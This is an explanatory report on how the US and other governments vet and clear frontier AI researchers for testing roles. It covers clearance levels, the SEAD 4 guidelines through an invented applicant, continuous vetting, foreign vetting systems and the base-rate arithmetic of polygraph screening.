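# Security vetting and accountability when governments hire frontier AI researchers

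## What is security vetting, and which AI researchers face it?

Security vetting is how a government decides whether it can trust a person with its secrets, buildings and computer systems. Officials confirm who the person is, look into their past and judge what they find against written standards. If the job involves secrets, a person who passes receives a security clearance, which makes them eligible to receive classified information up to a stated level. Governments developed vetting for soldiers, diplomats, spies and weapons scientists. Since 2023 the United States and Britain have also wanted people who can test frontier AI models (the most capable current general-purpose systems), and most such people work for the few companies that make these models.

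In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its unit for testing frontier models. (Official pages of late 2026 call the unit CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Accounts differ on whether he had properly started the job before he lost it, which matters because employees and applicants have different rights when a government changes its mind. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through onboarding. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that he took office and left in less than a week. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security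 Concerns Grow* reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign days into the job, and that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

Before a less prominent researcher moves from a company to a government testing team, they should ideally have proved their identity and citizenship, and the agency should have found them suitable for government employment. If the work involves secrets, they also need a clearance. They must also deal with their financial interests, which for someone from an AI company often include shares or options in a firm whose models the government tests. The paperwork for these can come later. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, gives new staff 30 days from onboarding to file a confidential financial disclosure. Any conflict of interest must be dealt with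 sooner, because federal criminal law broadly bars employees from official matters that affect their own finances. A tester who owns Anthropic shares has a conflict as soon as an Anthropic model arrives for testing.

### Secrets, clearances and suitability

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted because its release would harm national security. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Britain also has three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, but the lowest covers routine government business.

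A person whose clearance matches a file's classification level must also need the information for their task before they can see it, a requirement known as "need to know". For example, a biologist with a Top Secret clearance who tests whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen is not entitled to see Top Secret papers about submarines.

Some material has extra access restrictions. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is US intelligence material that agencies hold in separate compartments, each of which needs its own approval. TS/SCI in a job notice means a Top Secret clearance and eligibility for such compartments. A special access programme is a classified programme with tighter access rules than its classification level requires.

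Under the 2009 order, the government could classify only information that it owned, produced, commissioned or controlled. A model that a company built with its own money and sells to the public therefore does not become a state secret just because it is dangerous. Material connected with testing the model may well be secret, such as intelligence about how a hostile state breaks into networks, test questions that draw on that intelligence, or a result that exposes a weakness in the government's own defences. Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate category, Restricted Data, which the Act of 1954 kept in revised form. The government has long held that information about nuclear weapon design falls into this category from the moment anyone creates it. On that view, a commercial model that worked out a usable design would have produced classified information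 even though no official had classified it.

Suitability is a separate finding from clearance, though people often confuse the two. A person is suitable if their character and conduct make them fit for government employment, whether or not the job involves secrets. A serious crime, a dismissal for misconduct or a lie on the application form can count against them. The decision on a clearance covers some of the same ground, but officials also consider whether the person might give secrets away, under pressure or by choice, so they look at debts, foreign relatives and foreign loyalties. A researcher with a clean record and close family in a rival state may therefore be suitable for federal employment and still fail to get a clearance.

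### What the testing jobs require

Much government testing of AI involves no classified information. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its name in June 2025, the unit's tasks included leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose national security risks, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI's job notices from before its latest name change support this.

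NIST's Frontier Assessment team measures what American and foreign models can do and helps other teams assess cyber, biological and chemical risks. The conditions NIST listed for a post on the team were suitability for federal employment, a drug test, a financial disclosure form and, for men born after 1959, registration for military conscription. They did not include a security clearance. NIST set the same conditions for the Agent Security team, which attacks AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to find their weak points. More surprisingly, it also set them for a scientist who would run what it called "national security-related evaluations" of biological models.

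For the cyber team, NIST wanted someone to map the real methods of hostile hackers onto CAISI's tests and brief senior officials on the results. It added a current TS/SCI clearance to the usual conditions, saying the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". In a similar notice reposted on a job board, NIST sought a leading specialist for the chemical and biological security team and also required a current TS/SCI clearance.

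Only one of the two biology posts requires a clearance on entry, and the reason seems to be whom the employee works with. The scientist in that post coordinates with the rest of the government and represents the team in interagency working groups, where classified intelligence is discussed, while the other scientist adapts models, assembles data and runs tests. The danger of the subject cannot explain the difference, because both posts concern models that might help someone make a weapon.

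Some of these notices require a "current" clearance. Nobody in the United States can apply for a clearance on their own; a government agency or a contractor with classified work must sponsor them. A researcher who has spent a whole career at an AI company without being cleared therefore cannot meet the requirement by offering to undergo vetting. The notices are better evidence of who can start work than of who will never need a clearance, because an agency that does not require one from applicants may still sponsor a new employee for one later.

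NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists US citizenship as a condition of employment anywhere in the unit. A Canadian or Indian researcher who is not also a US citizen therefore cannot take a staff job there, even to run unclassified tests.

The government may be shifting toward classified testing of AI models. In 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary process in which developers submit models to the government for classified testing for up to 30 days, after which they can release them to other trusted partners, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute. Administration officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. If most testing becomes classified, more government testers will need clearances. Some AI company employees, including researchers who never considered leaving the private sector, will probably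 need them too, because a developer with no cleared staff could not learn the details of what the testers found.

### Who hires, and where the experts are

CAISI is the most visible American employer of model testers, but it is small. It is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In December 2025 it advertised for a research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. At those rates, $10 million would cover roughly 50 to 80 salaries and nothing else. On a page updated on 30 September 2026, NIST listed six CAISI teams and reported that none was hiring. Its director, Fall, had resigned after about three months, and the head of NIST was standing in.

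In late 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offered guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organisations, which are looser ties to the unit than a staff job. The same page mentioned close partnerships with the intelligence community, which helps explain why a civilian measurement agency wanted people with TS/SCI clearances.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models from within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the United States, the Energy Department's national laboratories also employ AI researchers. At Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, they work beside the people who design nuclear weapons, and the department has its own clearances, called Q and L, for access to Restricted Data. Contractors run these laboratories, so most of the staff are not civil servants,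 but the government still vets them for access to secrets. Among the defence agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research that mostly takes place elsewhere, some of it open. The intelligence agencies clear practically everyone they employ. An AI researcher's chance of facing a full investigation therefore depends heavily on which organisation hires them.

The Institute for Law & AI studied how Washington could find specialists in an AI emergency. Based on interviews in government, industry, universities and non-profit organisations, it judged in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the vast majority of American experts in AI security work outside government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security problems. Others work at universities, at small non-profit laboratories such as Redwood Research, or at RAND and MITRE,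 which run federally funded research centres. Government teams, including CAISI, are typically small and overextended.

Pay is the obvious reason. Federal pay ceilings keep salaries well below what the companies offer, and the institute thinks that employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive even if the law allowed it. Its other reason is the speed of the field. The people building the newest systems have the most current knowledge, and a bigger budget doesn't seem able to change that. A government evaluator sees an unreleased model when its developer chooses to share it, perhaps for a few weeks, while the developer's own staff have worked with it for months.

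The institute did not take a census, and it was arguing for a reserve corps of outside experts, which presupposes a shortage inside government. Still, CAISI's budget and vacancies give no reason to doubt its account. A government that needs expertise must therefore mostly recruit or borrow people from the companies it is checking. The institute lists the obstacles: clearances that only US citizens can obtain, drug rules that deter some Silicon Valley candidates, and conflict-of-interest rules that affect stock options.

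### Three kinds of accountability

Demands that secret AI work should be "accountable" can mean quite different things, depending on who owes an answer to whom.

Vetting makes employees accountable to the state. Researchers who take a government post accept duties to guard its secrets, disclose their finances and submit to checks on their conduct. The state can enforce these duties by withdrawing a clearance, ending the employment or, in serious cases, prosecuting. CAISI's staff can have substantial obligations even without a clearance. NIST may put a new recruit on a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The agency can let the job end without proving that the employee did anything wrong.

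A legislator who asks for accountability is more likely to mean that the programme should answer to the legislature and the public for what its testers examine, what they find, and whether anyone acts on the findings. AP reported that in August 2026 Congress began to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told AP that officials should be justifying such decisions in public and were not. Being strict with employees does nothing to meet this demand and may obstruct it, because an employee's promise of secrecy keeps information from members of Congress who have no authorised way to ask for it, as well as from foreign spies.

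Finally, the state owes an employee it judges at least a reason for an adverse decision, a chance to dispute the facts, and someone other than the original decision-maker to hear the dispute. Governments are often reluctant to give a reason, since it may be secret or come from an informant, and sometimes they give hardly any. The Commerce Department official who spoke to Mitchell about Burns thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Press reports suggested that he lost the job because of his years at Anthropic, but those reports are not an official finding that he could appeal.

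## How does a state decide whether to trust a researcher with secrets?

Burns lost his post without any official finding against him, but a clearance decision follows written rules. In the United States, an official assesses the applicant's life under thirteen published guidelines and may grant the clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with the country's interests.

Mira is an invented applicant. She was born in Brazil, became a US citizen twelve years ago and holds both passports. Her husband is a Brazilian citizen with US permanent residence. She spent four years testing models at an American AI company and still owns shares in it. Last year she ate cannabis sweets at three parties in California, where state law lets adults buy them. A government cyber team now wants to hire her for a job that requires a Top Secret clearance and access to SCI.

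### From sponsorship to polygraph

The agency that wants Mira has to sponsor her. It first assesses how much harm someone in the job could do, because that determines how deep the investigation goes. This step also matters for testers who will never see a secret. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), also cover "sensitive positions", which are jobs whose holders could materially damage national security even without access to classified information. An agency could reasonably put a tester who handles unreleased models in this category, and the tester would then face the same thirteen guidelines as someone with a Top Secret clearance.

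Mira next fills in Standard Form 86, the questionnaire for national security jobs. She lists her homes and jobs over the past ten years, with people who can confirm them. She gives her husband's citizenship and immigration status, names her relatives and close foreign contacts, and declares debts, arrests, foreign property and any illegal drug use in the past seven years. Knowingly giving a false answer is a federal crime.

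The government is slowly replacing this form as part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a vetting reform that began in 2018. Agencies have relied on the same three forms for over 30 years, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who run the reform. A single, simpler questionnaire came into use in April 2026, but agencies had collected only a little more than 300 copies by the end of June. Almost everyone who applied in 2026 will have used an old form.

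An investigator then checks what Mira wrote. For most agencies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this. DCSA is part of the Pentagon and conducts around 2 million background investigations a year, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. It compares her fingerprints with the FBI's criminal files, searches credit and court records, and confirms her degree and past jobs. It also runs checks on her husband. Under a social media directive listed on the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page, officials may look at her public posts but may not ask for her passwords.

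Next, an investigator interviews Mira about anything odd on her form, then talks to her former managers, neighbours and friends. These conversations can reveal things that no database holds, such as a temper or a habit of taking work home. In its plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2028, DCSA intends to make virtual interviews the default. That should save a lot of travel, but an investigator on a video call sees much less of how the applicant lives.

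Years spent abroad are harder to check, because American investigators cannot freely search another country's police files or interview people there. This hardly affects Mira, who has lived in California for a long time, but it may be a problem for a researcher who came home two years ago from a laboratory in Zurich. Under SEAD 4, a gap is significant if the investigation has no coverage for six months or more of the past five years. The agency can still clear the person, but it must record that it did so on an incomplete investigation.

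Some agencies, mainly in intelligence, also require a polygraph test, in which an examiner records the applicant's breathing, pulse and sweating during questions. Scientists dispute its accuracy. Under SEAD 4, agencies may not act against Mira solely because the examiner read her chart as deceptive. But they can use anything she admits during the test, and they will normally turn her down if she refuses a test that the job requires. Whether Mira has to take one depends on which agency hires her or controls the material she needs, so two people with the same job title and clearance can have had quite different vetting.

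### The thirteen guidelines

The file now goes to an adjudicator, the official who decides. DCSA handles 85% of federal national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Computers can decide less complex cases, and the Performance Accountability Council counts 39 agencies, out of a target of 68, that use an automated service for them. Mira has a foreign husband and recently used drugs, so a person will almost certainly have to decide her case.

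Before SEAD 4 took effect in June 2017, intelligence agencies had separate guidelines for SCI, and their rule on foreign preference was very different from the ordinary one, according to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017). Officials studied the problem for eight years before settling on one set of criteria for everyone. The examples in the table are invented to show how each guideline might apply to someone who works in AI.

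| Guideline | What worries officials | An example from an AI career |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage, terrorism or the use of force against the government | Helping a group that plans to sabotage data centres |
| B. Foreign influence | Foreign ties that could divide loyalties or expose the person to pressure | A brother who works at a state AI laboratory abroad |
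| C. Foreign preference | Conduct that puts another country's interests first | Seeking a post in a foreign defence ministry |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Crime, poor judgement or exposure to blackmail | A secret affair with a colleague that a blackmailer could reveal |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking, above all during vetting | Leaving a dismissal off the questionnaire |
| F. Financial considerations | Heavy debts, unpaid tax or unexplained wealth | Failing to pay the tax due on a sale of company shares |
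| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgement | An arrest for drink-driving |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs or misuse of medicines | Taking someone else's prescription stimulants to work longer |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgement or reliability | Abandoning treatment for such a condition |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offences, even if nobody brought charges | Admitting to an old fraud |
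| K. Handling protected information | Careless or deliberate mishandling of secrets, including a company's | Copying a model's weights to a home computer |
| L. Outside activities | Outside work that conflicts with security duties | Advising a foreign AI start-up |
| M. Use of information technology | Misuse of computer systems | Probing a network without its owner's permission |

Several of these guidelines could count against an AI researcher who has never dealt with government. Guideline K covers a company's proprietary information as well as classified files, and Guideline E allows officials to consider a broken written promise to an employer. An adjudicator could therefore count a leak from an AI company against Mira. Guideline M could also affect someone who finds security flaws for a living, since unauthorised entry into a computer system can be disqualifying even if the person meant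 well.

Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator may not draw a negative inference solely because an applicant has had mental health counselling. This is one of the few outright protections the directive gives applicants. A diagnosed condition that responds to treatment need not disqualify an applicant either, provided they keep to the treatment.

For each guideline, SEAD 4 lists facts that may disqualify someone and facts that may ease the concern. Something that happened once, long ago, in circumstances unlikely to recur often counts for less, and candour also helps. A person who lost their job, fell into debt and arranged to repay it is in a much better position than one who earns well and ignores the bills.

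### How the whole-person test works

The adjudicator does not simply count how many guidelines an applicant has tripped over. SEAD 4 requires an assessment of the whole person, using all the reliable information available, favourable as well as unfavourable. For any troubling conduct, the adjudicator considers nine factors:

- how serious it was
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were doing
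- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether they took part voluntarily
- whether they have changed since
- why they did it
- whether someone could use it to pressure them
- how likely it is to happen again

The decision is what SEAD 4 calls "an overall common sense judgment", made without points or weights, so two sensible adjudicators could disagree about the same file. One serious problem can be enough for a refusal, as can several small ones that together suggest the person is unreliable.

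An adjudicator who remains unsure whether to trust an applicant must refuse them, whereas a criminal court gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt. The reason for the difference is fairly clear: a wrongly refused applicant loses a job, while a wrongly trusted one might give away secrets that cannot be recovered. But the government suffers little of the harm from refusing good people, and a rule like this gives adjudicators no reason to worry about it. That harm is probably greater in AI than in most fields, because so few people can do the work.

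The adjudicator may also grant the clearance but warn Mira that she could lose it after another incident. If her problems are too serious for a warning but manageable, the agency can grant the clearance with an exception. One kind of exception, a condition, adds safeguards such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. Another, a waiver, is for cases that would normally end in refusal, and the agency may use it only if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the risk. This gives an agency a lawful way to hire an unusually valuable specialist. However, other agencies can insist on their own review before accepting a clearance that was granted with an exception.

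### Mira's file

Mira's birth in Brazil is not a problem in itself. Under Guideline C, dual citizenship does not disqualify a US citizen unless it conflicts with American interests or the person tries to hide it. It helps that she got her Brazilian citizenship by birth. She should use her American passport whenever she enters or leaves the United States and declare the Brazilian one where the rules require it. SEAD 4 is a little untidy on this point, because Guideline C lists acquiring a foreign citizenship as a possible concern just after stating that it is not disqualifying by itself. Since 2017 agencies have had to use the same wording for SCI as for an ordinary clearance, so any remaining differences come from how strictly agencies read it.

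Her marriage raises a more serious question under Guideline B, which is whether anyone could use her husband or his family to pressure her. SEAD 4's exception for casual and infrequent foreign contacts cannot apply to a marriage. Adjudicators must also consider which country is involved and whether it is known to target Americans for their secrets. Mira can point to her long residence in the United States, her career and friends there, and her husband's settled life in California. If his parents are retired teachers in Recife, an adjudicator could reasonably conclude that she will never have to choose between them and her duties.

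Suppose instead that her husband is a Chinese citizen whose father works at a state weapons laboratory. Mira's honesty and conduct have not changed, but she is now much less likely to get the clearance. Vetters judge how exposed applicants are as well as how trustworthy they are, and applicants can do very little about their exposure. Agencies may differ most on this point. SEAD 4 leaves the final decision to the agency responsible for the case, and an agency that works against a particular country has good reason to worry about family there.

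Mira's shares should matter little to her clearance, because Guideline F is mainly about people who need money or cannot explain where they got it. She can show that her employer gave her the shares as part of her pay, and SEAD 4 allows wealth from a legal source. The shares would matter more if the company were foreign-owned and her stake were large, because Guideline B covers substantial interests in foreign businesses. If she still did paid work for the company, Guideline L might also apply. Ethics officials handle her conflict of interest separately and can make her sell the shares or keep her away from work that creates the conflict, so she could hold a clearance and still be unable to do much of her job.

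The cannabis is the weakest part of her file. Her purchases were legal in California but illegal under federal law, which governs clearances. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved approved cannabis medicines and state-licensed medical cannabis from Schedule I, the most restricted group of drugs, to Schedule III. Recreational cannabis stayed in Schedule I, according to National Law Review's *Marijuana* (2026). The move did not help even medical users get clearances, because Guideline H covers drugs in all five schedules and continuing use is still disqualifying, as Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) explains. A wider proposal to move cannabis to Schedule III was still waiting for a judge's decision in early November, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026), but it would not help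 applicants unless the government also rewrote the guidelines.

If Mira still uses cannabis, the adjudicator must refuse her a clearance. The Bond Amendment, a 2008 law, forbids agencies to give one to a current unlawful user of a controlled substance, and SEAD 4 rules out a waiver. If she has stopped, the whole-person test applies. She ate the sweets three times, at parties, most recently perhaps ten months ago. She can strengthen her case by admitting this, avoiding situations where people use drugs, and signing a statement that she accepts losing her clearance if she does it again. SEAD 4 sets no number of months after which a user becomes a former user, so much depends on the adjudicator's judgment.

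Employers also add their own rules. In 2021 the FBI set a rule that it would not hire anyone who had used cannabis in the year before applying, regardless of an adjudicator's view of them. The Institute for Law & AI wants agencies to coordinate their treatment of past drug use, with shorter periods of scrutiny or more waivers for specialists who pose little risk. Congress would have to act before a waiver could help a current user, but the proposal would help people like Mira, who now have to guess how a given agency will react.

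She would be foolish to leave the cannabis off her form, because the investigator may hear about it from a friend, and a deliberate omission is a separate concern under Guideline E. Most adjudicators would forgive three cannabis sweets at parties, but lying about them to an investigator suggests that she might also lie about a missing document or a foreign approach. If she tells the truth, an adjudicator could reasonably clear her on these facts or decide that she should apply again after a longer period without drugs. Either decision would be consistent with SEAD 4.

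### Access to intelligence and nuclear secrets

Mira's job also involves SCI, so an agency with authority over that material has to approve her. The adjudicator applies the same thirteen guidelines as for the basic clearance. Under the Bond Amendment, agencies also may not normally give access to SCI, special access programmes or Restricted Data to anyone who has served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, left the armed forces with a dishonourable discharge, or been found mentally incompetent by a court or similar body. An agency can waive these restrictions, but not the bar on drug users. Before Mira enters a compartment, she signs a secrecy agreement and an official briefs her on what the compartment protects, which is called being "read in".

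If Mira went to Los Alamos or Livermore to test whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, she would need a Q clearance from the Energy Department. Q is roughly the department's equivalent of Top Secret and requires a similarly thorough investigation. It covers access to Restricted Data and to special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The lower L clearance gives access to less sensitive material. A researcher with a Top Secret clearance from another agency does not automatically have a Q, but the department can use the earlier investigation instead of starting a new one.

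The Department of Energy once had its own version of the guidelines in its regulations. After SEAD 4 came out, it changed the rule so that its officials would use the national standards for both nuclear material and classified documents. If Mira applied to work at Livermore, the department would therefore ask the same questions about her husband and her cannabis as an intelligence agency would. The department still makes its own decision, and its adjudicators could answer those questions differently.

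### Checks after the clearance

For decades, people with clearances could expect little scrutiny between reinvestigations. MeriTalk's *DoD Personnel Now Receiving Continuous Security Vetting* gives the old intervals as five years for Top Secret and ten for Secret. Someone who fell deeply into debt a month after getting a Secret clearance might keep it for almost a decade before an investigator looked again. In June 2026 DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and now enrols people in continuous vetting instead.

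Continuous vetting relies mostly on automated searches of records. DCSA (2022) describes four steps. Suppose the police in Nevada arrest Mira for drink-driving. The system finds the record and sends DCSA an alert. An official checks whether the alert is valid, including whether it concerns the right person, and whether it warrants further investigation. If it does, investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator then decides whether to maintain, suspend or revoke her clearance. Arrest information can now arrive almost immediately through Rap Back, an FBI service that reports changes to a person's criminal record. After a pilot, DCSA extended the service to a much wider group of contractor employees in February (DCSA, 2026).

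The system can find only what someone has put in a record. Its databases cover crime, terrorism, finances and public records, so it is good at finding an arrest or a bankruptcy. It will not show that Mira's brother-in-law has joined a foreign intelligence service, or that a man she met at a conference keeps asking about her work. A separate directive requires cleared people to report foreign contacts and foreign travel themselves, and agencies can add further requirements. The government still depends on colleagues and on the honesty of the person it is checking, which is why adjudicators care so much about candour.

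Enrolment in continuous vetting has gone further for people with clearances than for everyone else. According to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), the Performance Accountability Council reported that all national security personnel were enrolled, and that it expected to finish enrolling people in "non-sensitive public trust" jobs by October 2025. These jobs carry significant responsibility but little potential to damage national security, and some AI testers without clearances may hold them. By the middle of 2026, only 54% of people in these jobs were enrolled. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor" and blamed delays in improving continuous vetting. GAO traced the earlier delays to a computer system that the Pentagon had been building for almost a decade.

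Someone also has to deal with each alert, and the person concerned may have to wait. A security manager at the contractor MANTECH told an official advisory committee in September that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes, according to ExecutiveGov. DCSA was still gathering information on how it handles alerts. About 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total, so even a small share of slow cases would affect many people. An AI company that lends cleared staff to the government could face the same delays when a project changes.

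### Britain's levels of vetting

Britain also investigates people in proportion to what they will see, but it publishes less about how officials reach a decision. Everyone who works for the government goes through the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which checks identity, recent employment, the right to work and unspent criminal convictions. Officials do not regard this as a formal clearance, and there are three main levels of national security vetting above it. The Counter-Terrorist Check is for people who work near likely targets or have access to material useful to terrorists. The Security Check is for regular access to Secret material and adds a review of the person's finances. Developed Vetting is for frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material.

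Developed Vetting is the closest British equivalent to the vetting in Mira's case. A vetting officer interviews the applicant at length about money, relationships, health, drink and drugs, and speaks to people who know them. The aim, much the same as in the United States, is to find disloyalty, dishonesty or a weakness that someone could exploit. The published steps do not include a polygraph.

Residence counts for more in the British rules than in the American ones. Applicants should usually have lived in Britain for about three years for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, though these are guidelines and departments can make exceptions. Officials need enough personal history to check, so the guidelines can affect a British citizen who has spent a decade at an American AI company as well as a foreigner who has just arrived. A machine-learning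 researcher who moved from Toronto to London four years ago would meet the usual expectation for the Counter-Terrorist Check but fall a year short for the Security Check.

Official guidance explains what each level involves and who needs it, but outsiders will find it much harder to learn how British officials treat a particular combination of facts. Britain has nothing on the scale of the anonymised decisions that the United States publishes in many disputed contractor cases. A lawyer can read dozens of those American decisions about foreign spouses or cannabis before advising someone like Mira.

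### Restricted laboratories in France

France also has two levels of clearance, *Secret* and *Très Secret*, but many of its researchers are more likely to face a different kind of vetting. A 2011 decree lets ministries designate parts of laboratories as *zones à régime restrictif*, or restricted zones. Anyone who wants to work in one, including a doctoral student or an intern, needs permission from the head of the institution, who must first ask the responsible ministry for its opinion. This applies to French citizens as well as foreigners.

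The zones protect know-how that may not be classified. French officials consider whether someone could use access to the laboratory to harm the country's economic interests, strengthen a foreign military, spread weapons of mass destruction or support terrorism. What the applicant would learn, and where they might take it, matters as much as their character. This approach suits AI better than a system built around secret documents, because much of what is valuable in a laboratory is in people's heads or in ordinary code. It also lets a government keep a researcher out of work that everyone agrees is unclassified.

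France publishes the decree and the general criteria but not the intelligence assessments behind a ministry's opinion, and a rejected researcher may learn very little about the reasons. Outsiders can therefore describe the procedure with some confidence, but they cannot say how evenly ministries apply it or how often the ministries' opinions are right.

### Political review in China

The Chinese government screens more openly for political loyalty. Candidates for many state jobs undergo a political review, *zhengshen*, in which officials examine their political record and conduct and often those of close relatives. Reviewers expect sound political character, which in practice means support for the Communist Party or at least no record of opposing it. American adjudicators also ask about allegiance, but they look for signs of disloyalty because under SEAD 4 there is no positive test for allegiance.

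People whose work gives them access to state secrets have further duties under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China last revised in 2024. The law divides these people into three groups by how important the secrets are. Their employers must review them before they start, they need approval to travel abroad, and for a period after they leave, the state restricts where they can work. An American who gives up a clearance must still keep the secrets but can normally take a new job or travel abroad.

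Controls on AI staff may reach well beyond people in this system. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Around the same time, The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a private AI company, could not travel abroad freely. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether officials used the secrecy law, gave informal instructions or left the matter to the companies. The text of the law is public, but China publishes no useful figures on how many people it reviews or rejects. This limits any comparison with the United States, where the forms, the criteria and many of the decisions are public.

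## How well does vetting find the people who would do harm?

American, British, French and Chinese officials vet people for different things, but they all assume that a person's past and present circumstances help predict what that person will do with secrets. How well this works depends on the quality of the checks and on the share of people checked who are dangerous. Because that share is very small, even a fairly accurate check can flag hundreds of loyal people for every spy it finds.

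### The arithmetic of false alarms

Imagine that an agency puts all its staff through the same test. Let p be the prevalence, meaning the share of staff who are spies. Let d be the detection rate, the share of spies who fail the test, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of loyal staff who fail it. Spies who fail then make up p × d of the staff, and loyal people who fail make up (1 − p) × f. Among everyone who fails, the share who really are spies is:

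p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the classic example. The council had asked a committee of scientists whether polygraph tests were accurate enough to screen staff. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where a coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Given one spy and one loyal employee, such a test would rate the spy as more deceptive nine times out of ten. The committee thought real polygraph screening was less accurate than this.

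Someone still has to decide how suspicious a polygraph chart must look before the employee fails. The committee worked out what would happen if a mildly suspicious chart were enough to fail someone, and what would happen if only a highly suspicious one were.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
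| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive setting, p is 0.001, d is 0.8 and f is about 0.16, so the formula gives 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.005. This means that only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. At the strict setting, d falls to 0.2 and f to about 0.004, and roughly one in 20 people who fail is a spy. The list of suspects is more manageable, but it misses eight of the ten spies. To catch eight of the ten and have half of its suspects be real spies, the agency could have only eight false alarms among 9,990 loyal people.

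A pass is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. The chance that any given employee is a spy is one in 1,000 before the test and still about one in 1,245 after a pass at the strict setting.

The problem is worse for a small team of specialists. In a unit of 60 AI testers with the same prevalence of spies, there is a 94% chance that nobody is a spy, but the sensitive test would still fail about ten of the testers. An agency that had struggled to hire 60 people would then have to investigate a sixth of them, very probably without finding a spy.

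One reply is that AI testers are more attractive targets for foreign intelligence services than the average employee, so more of them may be spies. If one in 100 were, 5% of the people who failed the test would be spies at the sensitive setting and 34% at the strict one. This is an argument for testing only the people whom foreign services most want to recruit. The Energy Department did something similar when it cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing a tenth as many people cuts false alarms by about nine-tenths, even if the test is no more accurate.

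All these figures overstate how well the polygraph works in screening. The committee relied on 57 studies, all about a specific incident, typically a mock crime that some of the volunteers had committed. Examiners who screen staff have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee may be unsure of the answer and react like a liar. Spies can also practise for the test. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Marta Velazquez and Ana Montes, two graduate students whom Cuba had recruited, travelled there secretly in 1985 for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top specialist on Cuba and reported to the Cubans for 17 years.

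Doctors who screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests usually have a more accurate test for the patients who come up positive. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It advised that, if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failure should only start an investigation and should never by itself be grounds for action against an employee.

The same arithmetic applies to background investigations, but nobody knows the numbers. To know the detection rate, an agency would have to know how many spies it had cleared by mistake, and it learns about those only when it catches them. Combining several checks ought to help, because a loyal person who fails one by bad luck will probably pass the next. However, the checks can miss some of the same people. A spy with no debts, no arrests and admiring neighbours will look good on the questionnaire, in the record searches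 and in the interviews. The committee looked for serious research on combining the polygraph with other methods and found none.

### Most known spies had already passed

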